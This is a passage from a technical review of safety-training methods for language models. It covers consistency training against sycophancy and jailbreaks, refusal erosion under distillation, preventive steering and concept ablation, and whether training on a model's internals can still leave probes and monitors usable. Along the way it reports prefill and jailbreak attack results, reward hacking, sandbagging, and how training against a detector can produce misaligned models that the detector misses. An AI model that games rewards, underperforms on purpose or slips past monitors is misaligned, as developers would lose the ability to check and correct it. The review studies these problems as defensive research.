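The methods differed much more on jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues trained on requests that the model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised. The next table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the model answered harmless requests that looked harmful, each averaged over two test sets.

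| Model | Attacks that succeed: untrained | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 19.4% | 9.5% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% | 19.1% | 10.5% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 57.8% | 27.0% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% | 47.5% | 14.7% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 38.1% | 5.7% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 75.5% |

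On Gemini, BCT stopped about 90% of the attacks that had worked before, and ACT stopped about a third. BCT also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. ACT had little effect on how the Gemma models responded to these requests. In Gemini the rate fell by 5.5 points, but the two sets contain only 191 prompts, so the fall could be due to chance.

BCT models refused more harmless requests partly because of how Irpan and colleagues chose which version of each model to report. They picked the run with the best combined score on separate validation data, and some other BCT runs on Gemini refused fewer harmless requests but were slightly less safe. Still, ACT did not reduce successful attacks much at any of the settings they tried on Gemini.

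The answers also differed in style. Both methods sometimes produced a flat refusal and sometimes a reply that played along with the scenario but withheld the dangerous information. ACT produced more of these evasions, and its refusals explained more. Both kinds of answer get the same safety score, although they might reflect rather different dispositions.

Answer length may explain the gap on jailbreaks. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which the model chooses just after the tokens whose activations ACT trains. The answer to a disguised request can be hundreds of words long, and the model can attend to the disguise as it generates each one. BCT trains the model on all of those words.

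### Two losses, two solutions

Gemma 3 4B resisted wrong suggestions almost equally often after training on either loss, 73.3% and 74.0% of the time, but the two losses seem to teach it different things. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training on only one. Training with BCT increased the distance between activations on clean and wrapped prompts, which ACT minimises, and training with ACT barely changed the cross-entropy loss that BCT minimises.

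Training only on outputs can therefore produce the desired behaviour while the model's internal response to a misleading cue moves further from its internal response to a clean prompt. Similar internal responses to the two prompts also do not make the model more likely to write the particular answer it would have given to the clean prompt.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and added two methods, one matching attention weights and the other matching activations inside the MLP blocks. In Gemma 3 4B, training with any of the three internal methods also reduced the losses of the other two. All three shifted the model's activations in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in a middle layer. BCT's shift was nearly unrelated to theirs in that layer and partly opposed to theirs in a deeper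 one. Copying a single late activation from the ACT model into the original model corrected 78% of the answers that ACT training had corrected.

But their result for BCT is hard to interpret, because BCT had not made this model less sycophantic on the same kind of question. The bias score was 0.520 before training and 0.524 afterwards. BCT's shift may differ from the others only because BCT did not reduce sycophancy. The experiment by Irpan and colleagues is better evidence, since both of their methods worked.

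Irpan and colleagues expected either that the activations would be too hard to train or that ACT would clearly beat BCT because it constrains the computation more directly. Instead, they found that ACT ranged from less effective than BCT to slightly better, though it tended to have fewer side effects.

### Whether the comparison handicapped activation training

ACT's loss had a weight of 0.0001, compared with 1 for BCT, but this probably put ACT at little disadvantage when it ran alone. Irpan and colleagues used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant multiplying the only loss largely cancels out. They also searched over learning rates for each method.

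The weight matters more when the two losses are combined. Gemini trained with both let 6.6% of attacks succeed and answered 75.7% of harmless requests, almost the same as with BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradients overwhelmed ACT's and that a better balance might help, so the experiment doesn't show that activation training adds nothing to output training.

The stronger objection to ACT is that it uses only the prompt. Tests by Gautam and colleagues show that how much this matters depends on where the fault appears. In the table below, the sycophancy rows are averages over five models, the row on supplied openings is an average over two, and the last row is for Gemma 3 27B. "Bias" is how much more often a model picks an answer when a cue suggests it.

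| Test (lower is better) | Untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of original bias left, new multiple-choice questions | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Share of original bias left, MMLU | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Agreement with the user's stated views (no sycophancy = 50%) | 90% | 80% | 78% |
| Extra harmful answers when an attacker supplies the first words of the reply | 44% | 65% | 0% |
| Distressed replies after the user has rejected 20 answers | 62% | 90% | 0% |

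On multiple-choice questions, ACT removed nearly all the bias and BCT removed very little, so ACT can do much better than match BCT. But BCT may have been poorly tuned here. It also failed to reduce jailbreaks in Gemma 3 27B, where the success rate on one test set went from 49% to 51%. Irpan and colleagues, by contrast, had used BCT to cut the rate for the same model from 76% to 11% on a version of the same test set.

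ACT's success on multiple-choice questions barely carried over to questions about the user's views, such as their politics, where both methods left most of the sycophancy in place. ACT may have taught the model mainly to ignore a particular kind of cue, since a disposition to be honest under social pressure should have reduced sycophancy on both kinds of question.

The last two tests show a limit of training only on prompt activations. A transformer processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so if an attacker supplies the first words of the reply, the activations for the prompt stay the same. ACT's loss is therefore zero from the start, and the model learns nothing from it. BCT compares predictions after the inserted words, where the attack takes effect.

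In the distress test, the clean prompt is only the original question, while the wrapped version is a long conversation. Gautam and colleagues widened the comparison to include the latest answer and its rejection, but the clean prompt has no matching text for these. They also argue that distress occupies only a few directions in the residual stream, so a loss that treats every direction equally puts little weight on the ones that matter for distress.

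A fairer test of ACT would put the same good answer after both prompts and match the activations over the answer as well. This would require a written answer, as BCT does, but it would show whether ACT's weakness on jailbreaks comes from supervising activations or from supervising them only before the answer.

### When the target is itself flawed

Both methods rely on the model behaving well on clean prompts. Suppose a model endorses a false claim on 40% of clean prompts and 60% of wrapped ones. Perfect consistency training would lower the wrapped rate only to 40%. If the clean rate were 80%, the same training would raise the wrapped rate to 80%. Irpan and colleagues recognised this risk and filtered their data so that the model's behaviour on clean prompts was safe.

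In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the model starts with a fault. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults, then applied one of seven consistency methods and measured the fault again. Five of the methods train a model on its own outputs, and the other two are ACT and BCT. The table covers ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each combination.

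| Fault | ACT: runs in which it fell | Average change (points) | BCT: runs in which it fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (cheating on how a task is graded) | 100% | −55.2 | 95% | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after narrow training on bad advice) | 95% | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation (judging a restaurant review by one irrelevant word) | 30% | +9.5 | 70% | −13.2 |
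| Sycophancy (confirming wrong sums) | 10% | +18.8 | 35% | +10.0 |

ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the models each group started with. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models that rarely flattered on clean prompts, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too.

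That explanation is plausible in general but doesn't fit the paper's example pair very well. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so it contains no opinion to agree with. The wrapped prompt states a wrong answer and asks whether it is right. The two prompts share almost no wording at the end, so ACT would have had to match either a few closing tokens or the states of different words, and neither is a good test of the method.

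The large improvements on reward hacking need similar caution, because ACT and BCT may have damaged the models so badly that they could no longer carry out the cheat. The models averaged 28% on MMLU after ACT and 26% after BCT, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. The size of the damage is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by base model gives averages of only 25% to 42% for the other five methods, which doesn't match the 52% average.

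Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary between situations and strengthens stable ones. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, which followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. Scale may change which faults are stable. At 70 billion parameters, the methods that use a model's own outputs increased reward hacking in all ten runs. Africa and Mani didn't test ACT at that size.

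If a developer uses an old model to train a successor, the old model's most consistent faults would be the most likely to survive, and a loss that measures only agreement can't distinguish them from its values. Africa and Mani expect deliberate deception to be a stable fault of this kind, but they did not test this. They recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and repeating safety tests afterwards. In one comparison of methods that use the model's own outputs, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in a base Llama model but hardly changed in the post-trained version.

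### How output distillation moves the refusal direction

Irpan and colleagues' BCT runs changed the model's internals even though the loss covered only outputs. The same can happen when the teacher is a separate model, as in the distillation experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, who measured how far each student's refusal direction moved. At each layer, this direction is the difference between the student's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, scaled to length 1:

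r = (mean h_harmful − mean h_harmless) / ‖mean h_harmful − mean h_harmless‖

They used cosine similarity to compare r before and after distillation. They also measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along r. A smaller gap means the student separates the two less clearly. They trained each student once on text with special chat markers and once on plain text.

| Student | Training text | Cosine with original direction | Gap, before → after | Successful attacks (HarmBench), before → after |
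|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Chat | 0.53 | 369 → 176 | 11.6% → 19.6% |
| Gemma | Plain | 0.99 | 369 → 356 | 11.6% → 14.3% |
| Llama | Chat | 0.75 | 20.4 → 18.5 | 12.2% → 39.8% |
| Llama | Plain | 0.97 | 20.4 → 20.9 | 12.2% → 29.8% |
| Qwen | Chat | 0.54 | 118 → 83 | 17.7% → 30.8% |
| Qwen | Plain | 0.99 | 118 → 111 | 17.7% → 17.8% |

Within each family, chat training moved the direction further than plain training did and left the student less safe. This pattern did not hold across families, since Llama's direction moved least in chat training but its attack success rate rose most. After plain training, Llama's direction had barely changed and it separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than before, yet more than twice as many attacks succeeded. A student can evidently still recognise harmful requests while becoming more likely to comply with them.

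The harmless prompts used to measure the direction came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the direction could move because the student had learned to process those prompts differently, even if its response to harmful prompts hadn't changed.

The erosion can happen without a teacher. Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the students on only the dataset's reference answers. With chat markers, the attack success rate against Qwen rose to 31.9%, about the same as with distillation. Against Llama it rose to 22.5%, less than with distillation, so the teacher's probabilities did contribute there.

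They conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but their results for Llama suggest that using the same format for both matters most. In the table above, teacher and student always used the same format. When only one of them used chat markers, Llama's attack success rate was 11% to 13%, close to the original rate.

A trainer could try to prevent this drift by adding a loss like ACT's to output distillation. The student would learn the task from the teacher's outputs, while the added loss kept its activations on harmful requests close to those of an earlier version of the student. Another option is preventive steering, which adds a direction to the activations during training. Either method might make the direction less reliable for monitoring the student later. Such a loss might help for Gemma and Qwen, where the direction and the behaviour changed together. The plain-text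 Llama student became less safe even though it kept its direction without any such loss, so for a model like that the trainer would also have to supervise how the student responds to requests that its activations represent as harmful.

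## Steering or removing a concept while the student trains

A hint loss, like activation consistency training, makes the student reproduce a whole vector of activations. A trainer who cares about one disposition can act on it more directly by finding the direction that represents it in the student and changing the student's activations along that direction during training. Preventive steering adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations, and concept ablation removes it. *SafeSteer* instead steers the teacher's activations and trains the student on the resulting outputs.

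### Adding the unwanted trait

Preventive steering comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. It starts from a description of a trait in words. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, reimplemented the method as follows:

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. It also writes 50 questions likely to bring the trait out.
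2. The model that is about to be trained answers each question ten times under each prompt.
3. A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100. The trainer keeps a pair of answers if both are coherent and the trait scores at least 50 under the first prompt and below 50 under the second.
4. At one layer, the trainer averages the residual stream over the tokens of the kept answers, takes the difference between the two prompts, and averages it over the five pairs:

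v = mean h(trait prompt) − mean h(opposite prompt)

While the student trains, the trainer adds a multiple of this vector at every token (h ← h + αv), then stops when training ends.

Adding an unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of it the student learns, as a one-parameter example shows. Suppose the training answers display the trait at strength 1, and the student displays it at strength w + α, where w comes from the student's weights and α from a vector the trainer adds. If the loss is ½(w + α − 1)², training ends at w = 1 − α. The trainer then removes the vector, which leaves the trait at strength 1 − α.

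| α during training | Trait strength afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 |

At α = 1 the vector already supplies the trait, so no error remains for training to correct. If the trainer subtracts the vector instead, the weights have to change to make up for what was removed.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports this backfire in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice made 24.2% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, meaning coherent but clearly harmful. Steering it away from the misalignment direction during training raised the rate to 49.7%, while steering with random vectors of the same length gave 15% to 20%. The result held in all three training runs.

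Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested whether the method interferes with what the trainer wants the student to learn. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning unfamiliar facts can also make a model hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. With enough preventive steering to keep hallucination at its original level, accuracy was 79%, and the model's MMLU score barely changed. Subtracting the vector from the finished model instead reduced hallucination equally but lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37% and hurt MMLU performance. Preventive steering was therefore much more selective, although accuracy on the new facts was still 14 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

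They also applied it to harmless medical data that didn't induce any of the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their starting levels to about zero. The one-number model predicts this, since weights trained on data without the trait have to cancel the vector. The trainer can therefore push a trait below its starting level, but the coefficient determines how far, and the method doesn't indicate how much of the trait a good model should have.

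### Projecting the concept out

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning to limit what a model generalises from its training data. As Riché and colleagues describe it, the trainer first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and compares its activations before and after. They break the differences into a few main directions, and a person or another model reads the texts on which each direction is most active to judge whether it represents an unwanted concept. The trainer then starts again from the original model and removes the chosen directions at every step:

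h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the removed directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If h is (3, 4) and the only removed direction is (1, 0), the projection turns h into (0, 4). Strengthening the removed directions during training would not lower the student's loss. After training, the student runs without the projection.

The original experiments tested the method on emergent misalignment caused by training on code with hidden security flaws. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced the misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

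*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a way to find directions to remove without first training a model on harmful data. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the model's activations in the two cases gave a small set of directions. Projecting these out while the model trained on harmful advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

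The timing of the projection mattered. When Nadaf removed the same directions from a model that had finished training, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared.

But the model also lost the narrow behaviour that the data taught. Its score for giving harmful advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that both results depend on the same judge's alignment ratings, so a general rise in alignment would lower both. The experiment can't show whether the projection removed misalignment in particular or the ability to play any bad character.

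Riché and colleagues made the widest comparison of the two methods, with nine setups and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each dataset displayed a trait the student should learn and one it shouldn't, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice about extreme sports. On average, preventive steering offered a better trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than concept ablation did. However, the uncertainty is large, and they took the ablation directions from a different source than the original method did.

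The paper's own method did better than either on average. It replaces the vector with a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. The trainer attaches these weights to the student and keeps them frozen while the student learns its task, then removes them. The reasoning is the same as for preventive steering, but the trainer supplies examples of the trait instead of a direction.

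### Steering the teacher instead

*SafeSteer* starts with the same model as teacher and student. It uses 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find the model's refusal direction, then adds that direction to the teacher at one layer, so that the teacher refuses almost everything.

They then look for the words that express refusal. The teacher writes refusals to harmless instructions, and at each position they compare its probability for every token with the original model's:

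Δ(v) = ln [p_teacher(v) / p_original(v)]

The 200 tokens with the highest Δ at each position get one vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes form a set S. Finally, the student writes answers to 100 harmful requests, and the loss at each position compares only those tokens:

L = Σ_(v in S) q(v) ln [q(v) / p_teacher(v)]

Here q(v) is the student's probability. The table shows averages over seven safety tests and five tests of general ability. One of the five, AlpacaEval, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to an older model's.

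| Student | Successful attacks, before → after | General ability, before → after | AlpacaEval alone, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 | 96.0 → 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 | 96.0 → 94.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 | 92.8 → 90.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 | 96.2 → 95.3 |

The students' AlpacaEval scores fell by at most 2 points, whereas a student that had picked up the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests would have lost most of the comparisons. On 300 AlpacaEval prompts, the students' final hidden states also overlapped almost entirely with those of the original model, while the teacher's were far from them.

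This selectivity probably arose because the students trained only on harmful requests, where refusing is right, and only on words associated with refusal. The direction itself can't explain it, because it makes the teacher refuse both kinds of request. Extending the loss from these refusal words to the whole vocabulary lowered the average score on mathematics and coding by 0.4 to 3.9 points.

The Llama students learned little from their teachers. The steered teachers resisted almost every attack, yet the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B fell by only 0.2 points. The safety gains in the Qwen models were clearer, but all four models were fairly safe to begin with.

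### What the trainer has to know beforehand

Preventive steering requires a trait that the trainer can describe and the model can display when prompted. Riché and colleagues tested three setups in which prompts couldn't reliably bring out the trait, so they had to relax the filter on answers to get a vector. Steering still worked in two of them, but it failed to suppress sycophancy in the third, where a base model was trained on sycophantic data.

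Concept ablation in its original form depends less on foresight, because the trainer looks at what a training run changed and could find a trait nobody had suspected. But it requires a complete run that has gone wrong, and someone has to recognise the unwanted concept among the directions. *SafeSteer* needs examples of both kinds of request and a model that can already refuse, which rules out models fresh from pretraining.

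In each case the direction comes from the model that the trainer is about to change. This avoids the main difficulty of a hint loss between different base models, because the trainer can use the same verbal description to extract a new vector from each model, without a projector. A vector can also stay useful for a long time as a model trains. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in the pretraining of two models generally still steered the finished chat versions. An exception was the vector for evil in Apertus-8B, which had almost no effect on the chat version when taken from a checkpoint before 13 trillion tokens.

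### Directions that are incomplete

Suppose a student can express a trait through either of two directions, with strengths w and u, and the trainer knows only the first. Ablating the first direction by projecting it out leaves u as the only way to fit the data, so training raises u to 1 and the student learns the whole trait. Steering by adding the first direction at α = 1 already supplies the whole trait, which removes the pressure to increase either w or u. In a real network, the second direction may take much longer to learn, which would explain why ablation often works anyway.

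Nadaf cites a result from *Persona Vectors* that fits this account. Penalizing activity along a trait's vector failed because the model learned during training to represent the trait along other directions.

Misalignment may also have no single direction. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a misalignment direction from the harmful answers of models trained on each of four datasets, which contained insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, the cosine similarity was 0.27 between code and medicine and at most 0.12 for every other pair. Repeated runs on the code data gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code direction had no such effect.

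Nadaf's directions for four domains overlapped far more, perhaps because they came from prompts about a reckless speaker rather than from the answers of separately trained models. Until someone explains the difference, a trainer shouldn't assume that a direction found with one dataset will protect against another.

### Directions that mix concepts

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else preventive steering changes. They fine-tuned three models on data full of hallucinations while adding the hallucination vector at increasing strengths. The table compares training without steering to training with the strongest steering.

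| Model | Hallucination score with steering | Successful HarmBench attacks, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The vector affected refusal much more than hallucination. MMLU scores and coherence hardly changed, so a trainer who checked only those would have missed the change. The vector may partly have restored refusals that the hallucination data seem to have weakened.

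The side effect happened to be mostly beneficial here. With a sycophancy vector, however, the 14-billion-parameter model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while its score on another safety test improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single run.

Hallucination also fell much less in Tang and colleagues' experiment than in Chen and Arditi's. Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only one and used different training data. Either difference could explain the gap.

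*SafeSteer* has a similar problem, since its researchers have to identify refusal in the vocabulary as well as in the activations. When they chose the 50 tokens from the original Llama-3-8B's answers instead of the steered teacher's, the list consisted mainly of paragraph breaks. The student learned to insert blank lines where it should have refused, and the attack success rate on one test rose from 1% to 75%, which made the model far less safe than it would have been with no training.

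### Whether the effect lasts

The clearest evidence on longer training comes from a related method. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, few of which are active at once. They selected 20 features that could both cause misalignment in a healthy model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning on bad advice, they penalised the student whenever one of these features moved past its value in the original model:

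L_block = Σ_k max(0, z_student,k − z_original,k)²

This form of the penalty applies to features that increase with misalignment. For features that decrease, the two terms are swapped. Unlike a hint loss, the penalty does not constrain any other features.

After one pass through the data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six domains, and the students still gave almost as much of the bad advice they were trained to give as they did without it. Preventive steering offered a worse trade-off in the same comparison. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned even with the penalty in place. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one didn't prevent this. They found new features in the same layer that could produce misalignment, and penalising those as well kept the rate lower. We would expect this from the example with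 two directions if a method blocks only some of the routes to misalignment.

A full projection may be more durable. Nadaf found that misalignment did not return during a second pass through the data, but tested only one model and one extra pass.

It appears that no one has tested whether the protection from preventive steering or *SafeSteer* survives later training without the intervention. In the one-number model, a student that has avoided a trait has no special resistance to it, so it would learn the trait as usual from later data that display it. The refusals that *SafeSteer* strengthens could also weaken during harmless fine-tuning, as refusals did in the distillation experiments by Budathoki and colleagues.

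### Single traits and whole values

A trait vector may work in only some of the situations where a value has to hold. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found they worked much less well for summarising texts and writing emails than for the kind of prompt they came from. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that the same vector can work on one input and have the reverse effect on another. These results concern finished models, but a vector that represents sycophancy only in some conversations would probably prevent a student from learning it in those conversations and not in others.

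Values such as honesty also involve several traits. In the study of 36 vectors, every method of combining up to four of them weakened the traits and made the text less coherent. Even a perfect sycophancy vector would have the same limit as the sycophancy circuits, because it would control how much the student agrees with users but not when.

The directions Nadaf found come closest to a value, since they affect conduct on many unrelated topics. Adding them to an untouched model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned, and projecting them out during training eliminated misaligned answers in all 83 groups of test questions. But they represent a reckless character, and keeping that character out doesn't determine which good character the student will have.

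Installing a disposition seems harder than keeping one out. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model towards the misalignment direction while it trained on insecure code, it didn't become broadly misaligned. Their backfire result suggests that subtracting a good trait's vector during training on good examples might strengthen that trait, but they tried this only with a harmful trait. *SafeSteer* strengthened a disposition its models already had.

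A developer training a successor could therefore use these methods to block particular faults, but only faults that someone had anticipated and described accurately. The successor would still have to get its values from the training data or from a teacher.

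## Whether trained internals can still be used to check a model

An auditor can inspect a student using the same directions that a trainer uses to shape it. A common tool is the probe, a small, usually linear classifier that detects a property such as deception from a model's activations. Probe readings are useful partly because ordinary training doesn't optimize for them, so they may reveal a problem even in a model that has learned to give approved answers. Hint losses, probe penalties and preventive steering all involve the internals in training, and critics argue that the internals then no longer provide an independent check.

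### The held-out check

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned the objection into a rule. If an AI produces an output X by a method M, and developers can examine M with a technique T, they should train only on X, because they need T to detect misbehaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours aligned thoughts, but also unaligned ones that are harder to detect. Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI paper about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Experiments on written reasoning and on activations have found that training against a detector can weaken the detector.

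*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* supports the rule with a probability argument. Suppose 70% of training runs produce an aligned model, 25% produce a misaligned model that the monitor catches, and 5% produce a misaligned model that it misses. If training against the monitor eliminates the second outcome and keeps the ratio of the other two the same, the chance of an aligned model rises from 70% to 93%. But the chance of a misaligned model that the monitor misses also rises, from 5% to 7%, and the developer loses the warning it would have received in 25% of runs.

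The argument leaves out generalisation, as the post acknowledges. If the same training also aligned two of the five misaligned models that went undetected, the chance of an undetected misaligned model would fall to 4%.

Keeping the monitor out of the loss isn't enough either, because a developer who discards every flagged model and repeats the same training ends up with the same 93% and 7%. Mowshowitz accepts this and holds that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model puts some pressure on the monitor. A warning is most valuable when it leads the developer to change the training method.

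Much of the discussion in 2026 concerned a weaker requirement. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants some test of what the model is really thinking that developers don't train on and that doesn't resemble anything they do train on. This would allow training on some internals if other tools remained independent. Critics of such training reply that once developers have trained on activations, they have little else to check. Developers who have trained on a model's answers can still check its written reasoning, and if they distrust the reasoning, they can check its activations.

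### The case for training on internals

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended this research in February 2026. All alignment training optimises some measurable stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow measures based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Measuring internals might make some goals easier to specify, such as acting for the right reason or behaving well when nobody is watching. In the earlier safety-test example, the student's answers in training could not show that it relied on whether a request looked like a test, but a measure of its internals might have revealed this.

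Nanda also argues that an intervention has to be very robust if the model can do well at its task only by defeating it, but that a modest one may be enough if the behaviour the trainer wants is nearly as easy to learn as the unwanted one. Nanda worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because these could make the model hard to read with any probe of that kind. If the probe stays fixed, developers might still be able to train a new one afterwards.

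The checks that training on internals could undermine may also be less useful than critics assume. Nanda doesn't yet trust any lie detector and thinks developers' use of interpretability in safety assessments is still experimental. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) gives some grounds for this doubt. It tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). When the text that gave the behaviour away was removed, the probes' AUROC (the chance of scoring a random bad example above a random good one) fell by 8 to 38 points. A developer learns little from a probe that depends on such text beyond what they could learn by reading it.

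The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof. Critics expect companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown it does harm. Nanda expects the inconvenience of changing frontier training software to delay adoption, but another participant in the discussion estimated that the changes would take a few days.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to make internals a routine part of training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, proposes to find out what each training example would teach a model and then choose which lessons it learns. A simple version uses the features of a sparse autoencoder and scores each feature k by

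a_k = average over t of z_k,t (d_k · g_t)

where d_k is the feature's direction, z_k,t is how active it is at token t, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream. Suppose the example is a maths solution in pirate speech. The features with high scores include some for maths and some for pirate speech, and the trainer might want only the maths.

McGrath warns that projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails, because the model learns the style another way. The company's principle is to avoid "fighting backprop", and McGrath cites preventive steering and concept ablation among its inspirations. In a more ambitious version, a language model with a written constitution would review every training example and decide what the model in training should learn from it.

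Some critics fear that training on a model's internals will make them unusable for checking the model. In response, McGrath proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step. Testing happens once before release, so it can use slower and more thorough methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. McGrath concedes that all such solutions are still hypothetical. The most successful tools so far also share an assumption about how models represent things, which limits how independent they can be of each other.

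In Goodfire's first demonstration, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. One set of probes flags factual claims that are probably false. The model then corrects or retracts each flagged claim, and other probes grade the result to determine the reward in reinforcement learning. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the student's text, so the student can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations.

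Hallucinations fell by 58%, and the probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. This is encouraging, but Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the paper, shows that training changed the model's own behaviour only modestly. About 10 of the 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Most of the rest came from correcting claims as the model wrote, which also prevented later errors based on them. The probes may have kept working partly because the model didn't have to change much.

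Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. It raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026), and it sells intentional design to customers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI named Goodfire in November as one of four outside assessors, and that Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. A replication by a group with no stake in the method would therefore be more useful than another demonstration from Goodfire.

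### How much pressure falls on the reading tool

Penalising what a detector flags, matching a teacher's whole state and editing one direction differ in how much they could make an auditor's tools less reliable, though the debate tends to treat all training on internals alike.

**A detector penalty** targets the tool itself. Suppose a probe gives each answer y a suspicion score s, and the trainer subtracts λs from the task reward R. If the trainer computes gradients through the probe, every update acts directly on the activations that the probe reads. Standard reinforcement learning instead follows

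∇J = average over y of (R − λs) ∇ ln π(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to y. The score determines how strongly training reinforces each answer, but its own gradient doesn't appear. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review from the research group Aether, cites a proof of this by Taufeeque and colleagues and distinguishes direct pressure on a probe from indirect pressure.

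Indirect pressure can still do damage, but it doesn't always. Taufeeque and colleagues trained honest models by combining a strong penalty with a strong constraint to stay close to the original model. This worked for all four models they tested, and the resulting models did the task as well as models with no incentive to cheat. The review suggests that such training is safer when honest behaviour is easy to find, as it was for the hallucination probes, where a model can state what it knows and otherwise admit ignorance.

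**Matching a teacher's whole state** involves no detector, yet it affects every tool built on the teacher. Let d be the direction that a linear probe reads, and P the projector. Then

|d · P h_S − d · h_T| ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖P h_S − h_T‖

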